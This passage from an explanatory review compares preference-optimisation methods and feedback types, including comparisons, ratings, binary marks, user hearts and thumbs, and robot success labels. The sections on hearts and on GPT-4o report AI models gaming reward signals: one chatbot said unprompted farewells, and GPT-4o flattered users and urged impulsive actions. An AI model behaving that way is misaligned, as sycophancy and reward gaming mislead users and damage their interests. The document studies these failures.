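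When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on four sets of 32,000 preference pairs, a version of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) beat DPO and KTO on every set. The best results came from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had lightly revised the model's own response, so the preferred response was likely to be a real improvement on the original.

None of these papers compares KTO, BCO, DRO and QRPO on the same marked responses. Matrenok and colleagues left out KTO because it had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier benchmarks, and DRO because it trains a second network and had no public code. More recent work has moved towards new uses. For example, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt models to individual users in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*.

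### Uneven numbers of good and bad marks

Each comparison produces one winner and one loser, but responses marked individually can be mostly good or mostly bad. If bad marks outnumber good ones by ten to one, a loss that weights every mark equally will mostly train the model to avoid bad responses.

KTO corrects this with its two weights. If *n*_D and *n*_U are the numbers of good and bad responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

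$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32$$

With one good response for every ten bad ones and a weight on bad responses of λ_U = 1, the weight on good responses, λ_D, should be between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad responses matters more, the KTO paper suggests giving good responses less total weight than bad ones. To test the rule, the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses before training Llama-7B and set λ_D to 13.33. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

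BCO computes its shift from separate averages for good and bad responses, so the larger group doesn't dominate the shift. The larger group can still dominate the loss, so Jung and colleagues repeated good responses more often when training on HelpSteer2. For KTO, they report raising the weight on bad responses to 1.58, although bad responses were already the majority. That makes the recommended ratio about 0.4, so unsuitable weights may have hurt KTO's results on HelpSteer2.

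In principle, DRO and QRPO need no such correction, because the ideal implicit reward for each response doesn't depend on how many other responses are good. With limited data, though, the model will still fit the more common kind of response better.

### When people disagree about a response

The methods also treat conflicting marks differently. Suppose many people mark the same response, and 60% of them call it good. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, KTO's expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2σ(*u* − *z*), which keeps falling as *u* rises. The same happens if 99% call the response good, so KTO in effect takes a majority vote. BCO's ideal logit is the log-odds of a good mark, which is 0.41 at 60% and 4.60 at 99%. DRO fits the average reward, which is 0.6 at 60% and 0.99 at 99%.

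Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in following the majority when people contradict each other, though they acknowledge that doing so conflicts with many theories of fairness. They prove that DPO's best policy can still favour the minority's choice if the reference policy strongly favoured it. KTO's updates always make the majority's choice more likely relative to the minority's. DPO also moves the policy towards the majority's choice in this case, but it stops at a point that reflects the size of the majority, while KTO has no such stopping point.

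## Which feedback is best collected: comparisons, ratings or users' reactions?

Offline methods now exist for comparisons, numerical ratings and good-or-bad labels, so anyone collecting feedback can choose among them. They can pay annotators to compare responses or to rate or describe each one separately, or they can record users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Reactions are cheap and plentiful, but they are harder to interpret because users choose when to react.

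### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Public datasets usually contain either ratings or comparisons, and they also differ in prompts, responses and quality, so comparing them can't show which kind of feedback is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

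Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped pairs where those three differed widely or averaged to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs.

Comparisons and ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale misses many small differences.

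The table gives scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which a reward model has to identify the better of two responses. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Feedback used | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | Winner and strength | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Winner and strength | 92.7 |
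| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | Ratings, winner and strength | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons are 0.3 points apart, too small a difference to rank them on a test of this size. The plain Bradley-Terry model did worse, probably because it ignores the strength of preferences. Ratings capture some of that strength, since a 4 and a 1 are further apart than a 4 and a 3. The scaled loss accounts for it by counting a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The margin version requires a larger gap between the two responses' reward scores when the preference is stronger, but it brought no overall gain.

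Someone collecting comparisons should therefore also ask how much better the winner is. Asking for ratings as well seems worthwhile, because the two together gave the best result. However, the annotators compared the responses just after rating them, which may have made their comparisons more careful than usual. Turning ratings into comparisons produced weaker Bradley-Terry models in the team's early experiments.

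Ratings also make data easier to filter. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard everything below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and have no fixed zero, so they don't provide such a threshold.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used the comparisons to train language models with three versions of DPO, with and without the strength of preference. All three scored about 41% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 38.1% for the starting model. Training with REINFORCE, an online method, raised the score to 57.6%. The model wrote four new responses to each prompt and learned to favour those that the best reward model scored above the others. That reward model had also learned from ratings, so the new responses may not account for the whole gain over DPO, but the gain is much larger than any difference among the DPO versions.

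### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no marks

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote reasons for their preferences. Reward models trained to write such a reason before choosing a winner scored at most 88.1, while a similar model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Free-form explanations were evidently hard to use directly.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a general good-or-bad mark, such as KTO uses, can mean different things. On some Reddit forums the most popular comment is the funniest, while on a mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. Their method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), converts written feedback into binary marks, each attached to a stated principle. If a reviewer writes that some code fixes the bug but needs comments, the marks might be "accuracy: yes" and "inline comments: no".

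The source was a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three paragraphs of human feedback per response. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the principles mentioned in each paragraph. It marked each principle yes, no or partially and quoted the supporting passage.

The researchers then removed answers whose quotation didn't match the feedback, along with the roughly 14% marked "partially". The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had raised a similar one. Around 100,000 of the roughly 1.2 million principles remained, and merging those with the same meaning reduced them to 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the marks, and the majority agreed with 89% of them.

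The reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle, yes or no. Its reward is log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no), the same logit that classification-based reward models use. The table compares it with models trained on other kinds of feedback about similar data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can recognise correct responses.

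| Feedback used in training | Principle given at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley-Terry) | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One mark, helpful or not | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Marks on many principles | Always accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Marks on many principles | Chosen to suit each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Even a single mark for helpfulness did slightly better than comparisons, although the researchers used only marks on which all three annotators agreed. Most of RLBFF's lead on JudgeBench comes from choosing a suitable principle for each category of test, which gives the model information that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't get. When accuracy is the principle for every category, the lead falls from 7.4 points to 2.0.

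Choosing the principle can still help, because a developer often knows what matters for a task. On PrincipleBench, which tests qualities such as clarity and relevance as well as accuracy, the model trained on many principles scored 91.6 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on fresh responses with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with yes-or-no rewards and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the gain with yes-or-no rewards may come from reasoning, because the yes-or-no judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the Bradley-Terry model produced a score immediately. The yes-or-no approach also needs a lot of human work, since people have to write a paragraph about each response and the filters discard about eleven of every twelve principles.

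### Learning from hearts

Annotators follow a developer's guidelines, and their judgements may not match what users want. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of messages received one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to people continuing to use the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations may simply reflect that enthusiastic users give more hearts.

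The training set had one million examples, and the share of messages with hearts was raised to 10%. Messages with a heart were labelled 1 and all others 0. An 8-billion-parameter classifier learned to predict the label from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Raising the share of hearts inflates the predicted probabilities but doesn't change how responses rank, because it multiplies the odds for every response by the same factor, about 111. On later conversations, the classifier scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

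The classifier also predicted how whole models would perform. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot respond to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when it was tested on real users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is strong even at the lower end. However, none of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a measure can stop being reliable once a model is trained to optimise it.

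Han and colleagues then used the classifier to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model generated four responses to each prompt, and training made the response that a reward model scored highest more likely, with a KL penalty. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, scored responses to other sets of prompts. The experiment doesn't test strictly offline training on user reactions, because the policy learned from newly generated responses even though the reactions were collected earlier.

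The final test assigned users at random to one of three models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 19% to 37%. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

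Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16%. This percentage has little meaning, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. If its scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the 0.25 difference means annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss.

The model trained with the larger weight also began saying goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation, with messages such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the model replied with a farewell each time. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

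This happened mainly because a heart was an incomplete measure of a good response, not because the reward model predicted hearts badly. For the larger weight, it predicted a 33% increase in hearts, close to the 28% that occurred. The researchers also found that the classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

### How much does it cost to lose the pairs?

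Users usually react to a single response, so a reward model trained on their reactions has to learn from unpaired labels. Han and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy, using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at ranking held-out pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as training continued and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

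The small loss is encouraging for binary reward labels, particularly because the classifier saw only half of the responses. But each mark came from an annotator who had seen both responses and had to choose between them. Real users have no second response to compare, and most don't leave a mark at all. The test measures how much is lost by separating the pairs, but it doesn't account for these other problems.

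### Why silence isn't dislike

Most satisfied users never react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem using the example of users who copy a response. In their model, a user copies a response only if they are satisfied and also inclined to act on it. Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied with a response and half are inclined to copy a response they like:

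| Satisfied? | Inclined to copy? | Copied? | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | No | No | 35% |
| No | Yes | No | 15% |
| No | No | No | 15% |

Of the 65% who don't copy the response, 35 points are satisfied, so more than half of the silent users liked it. In general, if *q* is the chance that a user is satisfied and *t* is the chance that they are inclined to act, then

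$$P(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{no reaction})=\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

In casual conversation, where users rarely copy anything, *t* might be 0.02. Silence then lowers the chance that the user was satisfied only from 70% to 69.6%, so a label of 0 would be wrong for most silent users.

A classifier that labels silence as 0, such as the one trained on hearts, learns the product *qt*. A response can therefore score well either because people like it or because it appears when people tend to react. Suppose a useful explanation satisfies 90% of users and a farewell satisfies 60%, but 1 in 1,000 satisfied users leaves a heart for the explanation and 3 in 1,000 do for the farewell. The farewell then gets 1.8 hearts per 1,000 users and the explanation gets 0.9. A similar effect may explain why the chatbot learned to say goodbye.

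ImplicitRM, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains one network to estimate *q* and another to estimate *t*. It uses the formula above to calculate how much a silent response should count as good. In the first example, the response would count as 54% good and 46% bad.

The researchers tested the method by hiding most of the positive labels in three datasets of rated responses. On UltraFeedback, a reward model trained to count a missing reaction as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, the best earlier method explained 48%, and ImplicitRM explained 52%. The gap between ImplicitRM and the first model shrank as a larger share of satisfied users reacted.

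A basic limitation of the method is that reactions determine only the product of *q* and *t*. If 9% of users copy a response, *q* could be 0.9 and *t* 0.1, or the other way round. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the groups are correct. The simulations are promising, but someone using real reactions would need separate evidence about *q* or *t*, for example from asking a random sample of silent users whether they were satisfied.

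### The people who react aren't typical

Explicit negative marks, such as a thumbs-down, avoid some of this ambiguity, but few users leave them, and those who do are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that feedback often covers less than a few per cent of interactions and that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it.

The paper's proposed correction is to estimate satisfaction separately for each topic, then weight the topics by their share of all interactions instead of their share of the feedback. Suppose a chatbot has two kinds of user:

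| Topic | Share of interactions | Satisfied | Leave feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Conversation | 80% | 90% | 1% |

The true satisfaction rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%, but only 68% of the marks are positive because programmers supply more than half of the feedback. Weighting by topic restores the 82%.

Weighting feedback by topic works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to leave it. If 90% of users in conversations are satisfied, but only 1% of them leave feedback compared with 3% of dissatisfied users, then only 75% of the feedback on conversations will be positive, and no weighting of topics can recover the true 90%. A reward model trained on this feedback would have the same error, and would learn most about the users and topics with the most feedback.

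### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Even an accurate record of what users like can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

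Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the shift worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI also suspected that changes to memory and fresher data contributed, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm that data did on its own.

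The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI's trials with users normally count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with direct comparisons and patterns of use. Such a trial can't independently check a reward based on the same ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings will increase flattery and the trial will show an improvement. Meta's test of heart reactions had the same weakness, but the researchers also measured helpfulness and safety and read the conversations.

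In an earlier statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That is a sensible aim, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user keeps returning, are much harder to predict from individual responses.

### How Meta now combines annotators and users

A later project at Meta made less use of user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to make people chat more, but the researchers found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons from trained annotators.

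The researchers tried to predict five signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Only thumbs-up and continuing the conversation were reliable enough to keep, and the researchers used them to select responses for the model to imitate. They describe the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

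Annotators' comparisons also have limits. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of that month's judgements but only 57.5% of December's, when people were judging newer responses. One version of the chatbot also scored very well on the reward models while real users became less engaged. After that, Nie and colleagues treated a predicted win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

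They also tested whether it is worth paying three people to judge the same pair. Repeated judgements made little difference in training. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair was right on 71.0% of unanimous test pairs, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous judgements. Repeated judgements mattered more in testing. Training the same type of reward model improved its accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous pairs but by at most 1.2 points on pairs with a single random judgement, because noise in those judgements hid most of the improvement. A developer with a limited budget can therefore collect single judgements for training and save repeated ones for the test set.

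### From success marks back to comparisons

In robot control, the easiest feedback to collect is often a record of whether each attempt succeeded. These labels are already rewards, so an algorithm such as IQL or CQL can train on them directly. In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead convert them into comparisons in which the successful attempt is preferred.

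PREFORL trains the policy directly on comparisons to avoid learning a value function, which can overestimate rare actions when the data contain few successes. It builds on Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL).

Pairing recorded successes with recorded failures adds no information. 100 successes and 900 failures can form 90,000 pairs, but these contain only 1,000 judgements. The pairs also leave out actions that nobody tried, and CPL can end up favouring those actions.

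PREFORL therefore creates new failures. According to Papernotes' *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, a summary of the paper, it makes two altered copies of each sampled success. In one, it adds random noise to the actions, which produces behaviour outside the data. In the other, it finds the most similar state in a failed attempt and substitutes the action recorded there. It then minimises

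$$-\log\sigma\left(A^{+}-\lambda A^{-}\right),\qquad A=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

where *A*⁺ is the score of the success, *A*⁻ is the score of the altered copy, and λ is at most 1. Setting λ below 1 also discourages the policy from making both less likely. If λ is 0.5 and both scores fall by 2, the difference in brackets falls by 1 and the loss rises. With λ = 1, the loss wouldn't change, which is the weakness that allows preferred responses to become less likely under DPO.

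The scores in the table come from Papernotes. The first three rows show normalised scores for a simulated hand, and the last three show success rates for walking robots, where a return in the top quarter counts as a success. ReBRAC learns a value function and penalises departures from the recorded actions. CDE weights recorded steps by how often a good policy would visit them.

| Dataset | ReBRAC | CDE | CPL | PREFORL |
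|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 103.5 | 72.1 | 100.1 | 119.1 |
| Door, cloned | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 6.7 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 42.0 | 53.0 | 85.3 | 98.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 21.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.0 | 95.2 | 47.3 | 100.0 |

PREFORL did better than ReBRAC on all six datasets, often by a wide margin. Converting success marks into comparisons wasn't enough on its own, since CPL failed completely on Hopper medium-expert. PREFORL's advantage seems to come from the failures it creates. CDE came within five points of PREFORL on the two medium-expert datasets, so these results don't show that success marks are generally unsuitable for reward-based methods.

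The created failures are also guesses, because nobody has tested or judged them. If a robot can grasp a pen equally well from several angles, a slightly altered grasp may be just as good as the original, but PREFORL will still train the policy to avoid it.
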